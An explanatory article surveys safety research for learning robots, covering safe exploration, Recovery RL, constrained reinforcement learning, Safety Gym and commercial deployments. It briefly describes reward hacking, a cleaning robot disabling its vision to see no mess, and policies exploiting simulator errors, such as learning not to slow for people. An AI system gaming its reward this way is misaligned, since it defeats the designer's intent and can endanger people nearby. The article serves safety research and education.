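# Safety research in deployed learning robots: what warehouses, factories and homes actually use

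## The safety problems that learning robots were expected to have

A learning robot learns at least part of its behaviour from data or practice. A conventional industrial arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed, whereas a learning robot computes each movement from its sensor readings, using a function fitted in training. Learning robots pick goods in warehouses, and four-legged ones inspect industrial sites. Their use in homes is still mostly limited to demonstrations. They move with some force among people and breakable things, so they became a natural example for researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems come to do unintended harm.

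The example is well known largely because of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Much of the public argument about AI risk at the time concerned superintelligent machines. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the paper's announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. So the paper dealt with accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful results that nobody expected. Its running example was a fictional robot that cleans an office with ordinary cleaning tools.

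### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer who writes down the wrong objective can cause side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because the direct route is quicker. The wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. Even with the right objective, a designer may not have time to check often whether the robot is meeting it, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone, and nobody can inspect every such decision. The remaining problems arise during learning. Safe exploration means trying new actions without disaster, so that a robot can experiment with mopping strategies but never push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional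 shift means coping with conditions absent from training, such as an office pet that the robot might otherwise wash with soap.

Safe exploration and side effects are the problems that most directly affect the people and property around a robot. A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but the robot could also short a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible harm may not be feasible. The paper therefore proposed a general penalty for changing the surroundings, which others later developed into formal side-effect penalties.

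Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that engineers already had a way to prevent accidents during exploration, which was to hard-code safe behaviour. A robot helicopter, for example, can carry a fixed routine that overrides the learned behaviour near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. They said this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They expected it to fail as robots took on more varied work, because nobody could write a rule against every possible catastrophe. Their alternatives included learning from human demonstrations, practising in simulation, confining the robot to situations where even its worst action is recoverable, and asking a person before risky moves. They also pointed to methods that use separate functions for performance and safety and try to keep the safety function within set limits. Constrained reinforcement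 learning (constrained RL), the main tool that researchers went on to propose for safe exploration, is based on this idea. Nine years later, *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) still listed it first among the remedies for exploration risk, ahead of safety filters and human supervision.

### Reward, cost and a robot that moves bins

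A wheeled robot with one arm might, for example, carry plastic bins from a rack to a conveyor. At each step t, its sensors and software give a state S_t, which might include the positions of the bins, the arm and anyone nearby. The robot takes an action A_t, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left, and receives a number called the reward, R_t. The policy, usually written π, is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely as a probability for each action, given the current state and the history so far.

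An episode is one run from a starting arrangement to an end point, such as an empty rack or a limit of H steps, whichever comes first. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_H]. If a job has no natural end, designers multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1. RL then in effect optimizes over about the next 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99.

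Suppose the robot gets one point for each bin that reaches the conveyor. Early in training, its actions are close to random and almost none earn anything. A designer can help by adding small rewards for bringing a bin closer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots trained by RL, notes that such "dense" rewards simplify exploration. However, they do not make the robot's random movements gentler.

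Training might produce either of two policies. One moves 60 bins an hour and touches nobody. The other moves 80 and bumps into people three times. If the designer gives one point per bin and subtracts 5 per bump, the careful policy scores 60 and the careless one 65, so RL prefers the careless one. A penalty of 10 reverses the order, but the right penalty is a guess, and a still faster policy could score higher despite it. Using a cost avoids having to weigh bumps against bins. A cost is a second score, here the number of bumps, which the designer keeps separate from the reward and holds under a set limit. Moving more bins cannot make up for exceeding that limit.

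If the faster route also crushes a stack of cardboard boxes beside the aisle, neither the reward nor the cost changes, because nobody thought to include boxes in either. The crushed stack is a side effect, and constrained RL does not protect against it until someone adds boxes to the cost.

### Three ways to train a robot

The bin robot could learn its policy by RL in simulation. Engineers build a software copy of the warehouse, run many instances of it at once, and let the policy drop as many virtual bins as it needs to while learning. They vary friction, weights and sensor noise so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting, then copy it to the real machine. The more mature robots in the survey by Tang and colleagues were mostly trained this way, with no further learning after the transfer. Because a fixed policy does not explore, exploratory mistakes such as putting a wet mop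 in a socket happen only in simulation. The remaining danger is that the simulation misrepresented the real building.

Imitation learning does not need a reward. A person steers the arm, or performs the task with a hand-held gripper, while a recorder stores the camera images and the movements. Training then fits a policy that reproduces the movements from the images. Amodei and colleagues had suggested using demonstrations to reduce or avoid exploration. Dobb-E, for example, learns household chores from such recordings. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their training, Dobb-E's developers collected 13 hours of data in 22 homes and reached 81% success over 109 tasks in 10 homes.

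The newest approach is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers train VLAs largely on demonstrations, often from many kinds of robot, so that one model can follow an instruction such as "put the red bins by the door" without a separate policy for red bins. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) classes VLAs as a type of robotic foundation model, its term for a broadly trained model that engineers can adapt to new tasks or robots with little extra work.

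In practice developers mix these routes, which matters for safety because it can bring trial and error back from the simulator into the physical world. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* also covers robots that improved by RL on their own real-world experience, with people intervening. On hard tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved.

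### Where a safety measure can sit

A policy is only one part of a working robot. The table shows the layers involved in one job for the bin robot, from the instruction down to the hardware. Real products merge or omit some of these layers.

| Layer | What happens in the bin robot | Safety measure that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A supervisor types "clear rack 4 before noon" | Semantic safety: judging whether the request is harmful in context |
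| Planner | Software splits the job into steps: drive to the rack, lift a bin, carry it over | Rules about permitted steps and areas |
| Policy | A learned function turns images into speeds for the arm and wheels | Constrained RL or a side-effect penalty, both during training |
| Between policy and motors | Each proposed action passes through a check | Safety filter: altering or blocking an action that would break a limit |
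| Motor control | Conventional software turns speeds into joint torques | Caps on speed and force |
| Safety controller | Separate hardware monitors scanners and stop buttons | Safety-rated stop, whatever the policy commands |
| Body | The arm has a certain weight, stiffness and strength | Inherently safe design |

How much of the robot's control software a policy replaces depends on the kind of action it outputs. Tang and colleagues distinguish low-level actions (torques or speeds of single joints), mid-level ones (where the gripper should go) and high-level ones (whole skills, such as grasping an object). A policy that outputs joint torques replaces the motor controller, and any protection built into that controller may be lost. If the policy only chooses among skills, conventional software still controls every movement.

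Conventional software can also limit what a learned component does. Tang and colleagues describe a field test in which engineers put a learned cruise-control policy on 100 cars to smooth traffic and kept its commands within thresholds set by hand. This is similar to the helicopter's override. Kube and colleagues likewise think that factory robots in the near future may need layered systems, with reasoning and verification separate from the part that generates movement.

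### Three grades of evidence

A safety method can work in a paper and be absent from every robot on sale, so it helps to grade each method by how close it is to everyday use. "Simulation only" means that researchers have run the method only on simulated robots. A "real-robot trial" means that someone has run it on a physical machine, in a laboratory or in the field. "Commercial use" means that it runs on robots that do paid work or that customers keep at home. The grade applies to the method rather than the robot, so a commercial robot that learned to walk by RL but relies on a laser scanner to stop near people counts as commercial use of RL but not of constrained RL.

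The top grade is hard to establish because companies publish little about training. Tang and colleagues found that Unitree and Boston Dynamics had shown advanced skills in two-legged robots, but that no public technical report revealed whether the companies had used RL to produce them. In such cases, we can say only that no public document shows the method in use, not that the company never used it.

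Simulation deserves its own grade because its results carry over unevenly to real robots. In the tests for *F4R* (2026), a method for robots that learn from their failures, success in simulation and on the real robot correlated at r = 0.76 across 24 policies. However, one policy for hanging up a cup succeeded in 20% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones. Simulation can also overstate real performance, which is the more dangerous error. In the experiments for *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), several comparison methods did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably to hardware.

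These are success rates, and harm is harder to measure. Each cup-hanging policy had 20 real-world attempts. Even if all 20 had passed without a mishap, the true mishap rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How mature the robots were

In their 2024 survey, Tang and colleagues used a finer scale to grade published work on deep RL (RL with deep neural networks). Level 0 is simulation only. Levels 1 and 2 cover limited and diverse laboratory conditions, levels 3 and 4 cover confined and diverse real-world conditions, and level 5 is a commercial product. They based the grades only on the experiments that each paper reported, often a single real-world trial, and they admit that the grading can be subjective.

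Few systems reached the survey's top level. The survey marks each paper's level by colour, and the colour key ends at level 4. Commercial products appear only in the text, which mentions ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics for four-legged walking, and Ambi Robotics and Covariant, which reportedly use learned grasping to fulfil orders. Most commercial navigation systems still used classical mapping and planning, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the RL versions' lack of safety, interpretability and generalisation. For human-robot interaction, where people stand closest to the machine, the key ends at level 3. Most areas still lacked ways for robots to explore safely in the real world.

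That was the position in August 2024. Ter and colleagues repeated the scale a year later without a new count. The closest thing to a newer count, by Kube and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, measures something different. In March 2026 they checked 324 robotic foundation models against 149 criteria that might matter to a factory, including safety, speed of response, cost and documentation. The best model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of them, or 12%. Only 3.4% of the papers met any criterion on safety and compliance, which is about 11 models, all in the top 50.

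A language model, GPT-5.1, made these 48,276 judgements, with instructions to answer "no" when in doubt. A human expert also graded three of the models and agreed with GPT-5.1 96.6% of the time. However, the expert answered "no" so often that a grader who always did so would have scored 93%, so the error rates are more useful. GPT-5.1 wrongly credited 1.9% of the criteria the expert judged unmet and missed 22.6% of those the expert judged met. Because unmet criteria were far more common, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and across the three models GPT-5.1 counted 32 criteria as met and the expert 31. Both gave Gemini Robotics 1.5 a total of 18.

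A bigger limitation is that Kube and colleagues graded only what papers reported. A laboratory may have had a stop button within reach and never mentioned it, and a factory that installs one of these models can add safety hardware that no model paper describes. The 3.4% figure shows how little the developers of these models had published about safety by early 2026, but it doesn't measure how well the robots and safety equipment used with the models protect people.

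## Safe exploration: how robots learn without breaking things

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they will do. Safe exploration means avoiding serious harm during this learning, which is a separate goal from operating safely after training. The bin robot might flatten forty stacks of boxes while it practises, yet finish with a policy that never touches one. It might also practise for a month without a mishap and then hurt someone after staff move the warehouse racks.

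Safe operation and safe exploration apply the same limit to different policies. Let J_c(π) be a robot's expected cost in one episode under the policy π, such as the average number of collisions, and let d be the limit. Safe operation requires J_c(π) ≤ d for the trained policy. Safe exploration requires J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every policy π_n that the robot runs during training, including the first, when it has learned least about the consequences of its actions.

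Breakages also slow learning. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and fetch another carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

### Recovery RL

Many earlier methods trained a single policy to earn reward and avoid violations at once, a violation being any state that the designer has ruled out, such as contact with an obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues argued that the two aims pull against each other and gave each its own policy. The task policy pursues only reward, and the recovery policy only tries to get the robot out of danger. A learned risk estimate determines which of them controls the robot. The method works as follows:

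1. Before the robot starts on its task, people collect examples of violations, for instance by steering it into obstacles. The recovery policy and the risk estimate train on these examples.
2. At each step of the task, the task policy proposes an action and the risk estimate scores it.
3. If the score is no higher than a threshold, ε, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
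4. Both policies and the risk estimate go on learning from what happens.

The score is roughly the probability of a future violation, with distant violations counting for less. Thananjeyan and colleagues define it step by step:

Q_risk(S_t, A_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})]

Here c_t is 1 if the robot is already in violation and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a discount factor below 1. Together, γ_risk and ε determine how early the robot reacts. In the test on a real robot arm, γ_risk was 0.55 and ε was 0.05. A certain collision five steps ahead then scores 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, which is just above ε, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps ahead it scores 0.028, and the task policy keeps control.

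When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the software records the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed. For example, if the task policy proposes moving the arm left and the recovery policy moves it right instead, the software records the outcome under "left". If it recorded only the move to the right, the task policy would never learn that proposing "left" makes no progress. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded in a simulated block-lifting task.

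Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of six simulated tasks and three times on one main physical task. The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. Working from camera images, it had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They scored each method by the ratio of successes to violations, adding one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method on the real arm, and 2 to 20 times as high in simulation. We can't judge from the ratio whether the number of collisions was acceptable, and the paper plots the real arm's results as curves without giving totals.

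The data collected beforehand for the real arm also contained violations, in 649 of 6,000 steps. Recovery RL thus moves many of the collisions into a supervised session before the task begins. That is reasonable when the obstacles are plastic, but nobody could collect such data by letting a robot hit people.

The remaining violations had different causes in simulation and on hardware. In the simulated maze and the basic block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control during 83% to 98% of the violations, so the risk estimate had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the real arm, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations because the risk estimate had not detected the danger.

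### A legged robot with a fallback controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses two policies, but with limits chosen by engineers instead of a learned risk estimate. A learner policy practised the task on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg, until the robot came close to falling. A safe policy then took over and steadied it. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, compares the safe policy to training wheels.

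The robot switched to the safe policy if its current state was outside set limits: its body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, leaned more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. Yang and colleagues used a predictive model only for the switch back. In simulation, the software calculated where the learner's next ten steps, or 0.16 seconds, would take the robot, and returned control to the learner only if all the predicted states were within the limits. This took too much computing on the real robot, so they turned the prediction off and ran the safe policy for one second at a time. They also found that a conventional controller, tuned in simulation, worked better as the safe policy on the real robot than a learned one.

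Each intervention cost the learner a small penalty, which gave it a reason to stay out of trouble. The real robot practised three tasks:

| Task | Practice time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than its standard trot |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four hops, against two before practice |

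The runs were short. The two tasks without falls total 74 minutes, and a robot that falls 2.4 times an hour on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that much practice without a fall. The counts also leave out the preparation, when the researchers adjusted the limits on the real robot while it ran a random policy. For two-leg balancing, the learner had already practised in simulation.

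In two-leg balancing, the hardest task, the safe policy controlled the robot for about 82.5% of steps at the start and still 67.5% at the end. In energy-saving walking, its share fell from 20% to almost nothing. The learner could therefore explore freely only where it had learned to stay well away from a fall.

Prediction reduced falls in simulation. With no look-ahead, the robot fell 551 times while learning to walk with its feet close together. With 20 steps of look-ahead, it fell 204 times, but it spent nearly twice as many steps under the safe policy and received slightly less reward. With Recovery RL, which Yang and colleagues tested on the same task, the robot fell 603 times.

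Both methods have reached the real-robot trial grade, and both mainly protected the robot. Neither study counted harm to a person as a violation. A four-legged robot also has an unusually good fallback, because standing still is nearly always safe. A safe policy is harder to define for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil past a child.

### What a proof of safety assumes

Theorists have tried to replace such test results with guarantees. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method keeps the expected penalty for unsafe behavior under the limit in every episode of learning, with high probability, and that it finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. Because the exact effects of the robot's actions are uncertain, the software draws many possible models of the physics. It accepts a new policy only if the expected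 penalty stays under a stricter limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the policy will also stay within the original limit on the real robot.

The number of models needed can be enormous. Let p be the chance that a single random model is close enough to the truth. To include at least one such model with probability 1 − δ, the software must draw

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p), where p = exp(−k(½B² + φ)).

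In this formula, k is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, B limits how far reality departs from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. If B and φ are both 1 and we want 99% confidence, a robot with a two-number state needs 91 models. The legged robot, whose simplified model has a 12-number state, would need about 300 million at the same settings. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large and report that far fewer models suffice in practice. But a robot that uses fewer models than the bound requires no longer has the full guarantee.

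The proof also requires the designers to know a valid value for B from the start and to already have at least one policy that stays safely under the limit in every model they consider possible. It assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a person walking into the robot's path. Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average, so a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode permits one collision in every ten episodes.

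Vignola and colleagues tested the approach in simulation and on real hardware. For more complex robots, they replaced the type of model used in the proof with a group of neural networks. This makes the method practical, but the theorem does not cover the neural network version.

### Why most commercial robots do not need it

Companies have mostly avoided the problem of safe exploration by keeping trial and error away from customers. They train the robot's policy in simulation or from demonstrations and freeze it before release.

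The best-documented commercial case is Digit, a humanoid robot that Agility Robotics makes for warehouses and factories. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the procedure in some detail, but it is a customer story from the company that supplies the simulator, so it presents the results favourably. Agility's engineers build a virtual copy of the robot and add customers' building plans. They vary the width of the aisles, the friction of the floor, the lighting and the force of shoves. Digit's balance controller trains in millions of parallel episodes. Before release, Agility runs the trained controller in a second simulator that models contact between objects slightly differently, to find behaviour that depended on quirks of the first.

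Digit then goes to work without "costly trial-and-error learning on the warehouse floor", in NVIDIA's words. Its sites include a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia and a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina. Simulation training is therefore in commercial use, but that is little evidence of how safe the robot is near people, which depends on a separate stop system.

Learning from demonstrations also avoids exploration, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that small errors accumulate when a policy copies its teachers, and that the policy can at best perform as well as they did. As errors accumulate, the robot can drift into a situation that no demonstrator showed it how to handle.

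### What simulation leaves out

Varying the physics helps only if the real conditions fall within the variations. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the differences between simulators and the real world, lists many effects that simulators model badly or omit. Contact is one of the worst modelled, because real surfaces deform, stick and slip in ways that take too long to calculate exactly. Joints also wear out. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot making a sudden correction may have less strength than it had in training.

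Some of these gaps affect people directly. Simulated people usually move in fixed patterns and react to the robot in simple ways, which a policy can learn to exploit. If simulated workers always step aside, for example, the policy may learn not to slow down for anyone. More generally, RL searches for any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that exploits errors in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

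Google's waste-sorting robots give an idea of how large the gap between simulation and reality can be. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) trained one-armed, wheeled robots to move misplaced rubbish between recycling, compost and landfill bins. In test scenes, a policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the misplaced objects, and one that also had a poor starting policy sorted 46%. The full system, which was also trained on real experience, sorted 84%. While the simulator treated every object as rigid, the robots gave up whenever they saw a crisp packet, in simulation or in reality, so the team had to add packets that crumpled to the simulator.

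In this case, the gap between simulation and reality left rubbish unsorted. But a developer who relies on simulation for safety also needs the simulated collisions to be accurate, and good performance on the task does not establish that. The gap is the main reason some developers have gone back to letting robots learn in the real world.

### Robots that learned on the job

The waste sorters were the largest such experiment among the cases here. Over 24 months, 23 robots worked in three office buildings, and the training data totaled 9,527 hours of robot experience. Most of the practice took place in what Herzog and colleagues called robot classrooms, where 20 robots sorted waste that staff had set out. The classrooms supplied 540,000 episodes, and the offices supplied 32,500, about 6% of the total.

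A simple hand-written program, which picked something up about 20% of the time, collected the first real examples, so the robots did not start from random movements. Other policies came from simulation. The fleet then ran one version of the policy for about a week while the software gathered data. The team retrained the policy on all the data so far and sent the new version to the robots. The team could therefore check each version against recorded data before it reached an office, which is not possible when a policy changes after every attempt.

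Three measures limited the damage that a bad action could do:

- The software considered only arm positions in a box around and above the waste trays, and only base positions in a rectangle in front of them.
- Depth sensors built a map of the surroundings, and the robot cut short any movement that would bring a part other than its fingers into contact with something on the map.
- All movement stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object.

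The first two are forms of safety filter. All three work regardless of what the policy has learned, and none requires a person to watch. Staff reshuffled the waste and labelled the results, but Herzog and colleagues do not describe anyone taking control of a robot in difficulty.

The offices were harder than the classrooms, although success was about 93% in both when the researchers set up the same kind of scene. With rubbish left by office workers, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two quiet periods during the pandemic, and by 39% once more people had returned. By then the bins held spilled liquids, glass bottles and packaging too large for the gripper. These figures measure sorting. The study was a real-robot trial in working buildings, but it doesn't report a comparable rate of damage or injury.

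In 2025, Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots, used real-world practice to train a VLA called π∗0.6. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. It then learned particular jobs through Recap, a method that Amin and colleagues describe as a repeated cycle. The robot attempts the job, an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. A second model learns to estimate how many steps remain before success.

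The method uses these estimates to tell good actions from bad ones. If the robot seemed to be 100 steps from finishing and, ten steps later, seems to be 70 away, it has gained 20 steps more than expected. The software labels actions as positive if their gain exceeds a threshold for that job, and as negative otherwise. π∗0.6 trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and during deployment it receives the "positive" label as an instruction to produce the better kind. Amin and colleagues avoided relying on a common way of amplifying this effect because it can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

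The reward has no separate penalty for harm. The robot loses one point per step and a large fixed number of points for a failed attempt. In the espresso task, spilling coffee or dropping part of the machine counts as failure, but the penalty is the same for a small spill as for a broken machine. Constrained RL would set a separate limit on such damage.

π∗0.6 made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. During practice, the robot was a pair of arms on a fixed mount, so it could not drive or fall, and a mistake could affect only what was within reach. As with the waste sorters, the policy stayed the same during each round of practice and changed in the retraining that followed.

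Physical Intelligence's next method, described in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), trains a small policy on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates a second, while the large model stays fixed. The policy is trained only on the most delicate part of a job, such as the last millimetre of plugging in a cable. After 15 minutes of robot data, spread over two hours, half of the robot's attempts at inserting an Ethernet cable were faster than any demonstration by a human operator.

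The small policy starts from the large model's proposed action, and training penalizes large deviations from it. This keeps the experiments close to familiar behaviour, which plays a similar role to the known safe starting policy that Vignola and colleagues require. However, nobody has shown that the familiar behaviour is safe, and the small policy departs from it wherever it predicts better performance. Physical Intelligence suggests that such learning could eventually run during deployment.

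A Chinese company, AgiBot, may already have taken that step. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), its robots learned new skills in tens of minutes on a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. In April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced that its robots were loading tablets into test equipment on Longcheer's regular production lines, beside human workers, with a success rate above 99% over more than 140 hours. The company credits RL and checks in simulation but does not make clear whether the robots still learn on the line, so the public evidence for learning on the job comes only from the pilot. Neither account explains who could intervene during learning or what limited the robots' force when they made mistakes.

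### Whether a person who takes over makes exploration safe

Letting an operator seize control is a lot like Recovery RL with a person both judging the risk and carrying out the rescue. In their Recovery RL paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggested using the risk estimate to call a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is too hard to learn. Amodei and colleagues had already proposed asking a person before risky moves. In π∗0.6's training, corrections can show the robot how to avoid a catastrophic failure, so the person may prevent harm at the time and also make it less likely later.

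This only works if somebody is watching and can react in time, whereas the waste sorters' force limit didn't depend on anyone watching. During π∗0.6's practice, an operator monitored some attempts and the robot made others on its own. The robot received joint commands 50 times a second, so an operator who needs a quarter of a second to react would let through about 12 commands before intervening. That delay may be acceptable when a shirt is slipping off a table but too long when a finger is caught in a gripper.

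In Recap, Amin and colleagues used human corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past situations it could not work out alone. They note that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts do not correct it consistently. Yet the software labels every correction as a good action, so the robot is trained to imitate even the clumsy ones.

Having a person take over is therefore a form of safe exploration when that person watches every attempt, dangerous events unfold slowly, and something else limits the force of any fast ones. To judge how well it works, we would need to know how often operators stepped in too late, but developers more often track how much help the robots need. For example, a laundry business that uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold customers' clothes in laundromats and homes counts how many times its remote staff intervene. A falling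 number could mean that the robots make fewer dangerous mistakes, or only that they get stuck less often.

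## Constrained reinforcement learning: reward under a limit on harm

Recovery RL and the Unitree robot's fallback controller let one policy pursue the task and hand control to another when danger is close. Constrained RL puts the limit into the training problem, so that a single policy learns to stay under it:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward in an episode, J_C(π) the expected cost and d its limit. A robot can have several costs with separate limits, such as one for collisions and another for strain on its motors. Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process and can solve it exactly when it has few states and the effects of every action are known. A robot with a camera and a dozen joints meets neither condition, so it needs a method that learns from experience.

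### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the training software set the size of that penalty. The policy trains to maximise J_R − λJ_C, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points that each unit of cost takes away. After each round, the software measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

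The constant η sets how strongly the software adjusts λ. If the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for violations. If the policy is under the limit, λ falls, though never below zero, and training gives more weight to reward relative to the penalty. The update is simple enough that researchers have also used it to train language models.

The bin robot's careful policy moves 60 bins an hour without touching anyone, while its careless policy moves 80 but bumps into people three times an hour. In this example the limit is one bump an hour, which is far too many for a real warehouse but keeps the arithmetic simple. With η = 1 and λ starting at 0, RL first picks the careless policy, which is two bumps over the limit, so λ rises by 2 each round until it reaches 8. The careless policy then scores 80 − 24 = 56, below the careful policy's 60, and RL switches to the careful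 one. That policy is one bump under the limit, so λ falls to 7 and then to 6, where the careless policy scores 62 and RL switches back. The cycle then repeats, with two careful rounds for each careless one. The average is exactly one bump an hour, but in every third round the robot bumps into people at three times that rate.

Real policies can be slightly more or less careful, so λ often settles instead of cycling. Even then, the method is only meant to meet the limit by the end of training, and policies may exceed it during training.

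A fixed penalty keeps λ at one value. Designers can't calculate beforehand where λ would settle; if they could, they could often use that value from the start and get much the same policy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed how narrow the useful range of penalties can be. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but gave it a cost for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot's costs were very high. With a penalty of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

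### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy in training to respect the limit, including the early ones. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), works out a new penalty from scratch at each update:

1. The robot runs its current policy while the software records rewards and costs.
2. From these records, the software estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both.
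3. It considers only changes small enough for the estimates to be reliable. Among those that keep the predicted cost under d, it picks the one with the largest predicted gain in reward.
4. If no such change exists, because the policy is already too far over the limit, the software ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can.
5. It checks the chosen change against the recorded data and shrinks it if the predicted cost is too high.

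Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the next policy, π′, can overshoot the limit:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ caps the size of each change, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that the new choice of actions alters the expected future cost from any one state. The bound is loose. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, it allows an overshoot of up to 1,400 times ε. Even an ε of 0.1 would allow an overshoot of 140, so the bound gives little assurance to a designer whose limit is 25.

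CPO did much better than this in simulation, where it kept costs close to the limit while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. In one trial of the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot roughly met its limit for about 350 rounds of training, but then it learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, OpenAI tested these methods on a wider set of tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained RL as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration. It also introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robots and obstacle courses for measuring progress on that problem.

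Safety Gym has three robots: a simple point that turns and moves, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a target, press the right button or push a box to a goal. Its surroundings contain fragile vases, fixed pillars, forbidden areas and moving objects called gremlins, in a new random layout for each episode. The three robots, three goals and two levels of clutter combine to make 18 constrained tasks. Safety Gym counts the time steps in which the robot does something unsafe, and Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

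They compared CPO with two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, as a fraction of the results for PPO without a constraint.

| Method | Reward | Cost in excess of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
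| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost, reversing the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximations, which they thought broke down on harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of danger that the original experiments used to tighten the limit, though CPO had nearly met its limit in 2017 without it.

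With Doggo, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept close to the limit but earned only 0% and 5% of PPO's reward. Ray and colleagues concluded that constrained RL could not yet teach a legged robot to move safely.

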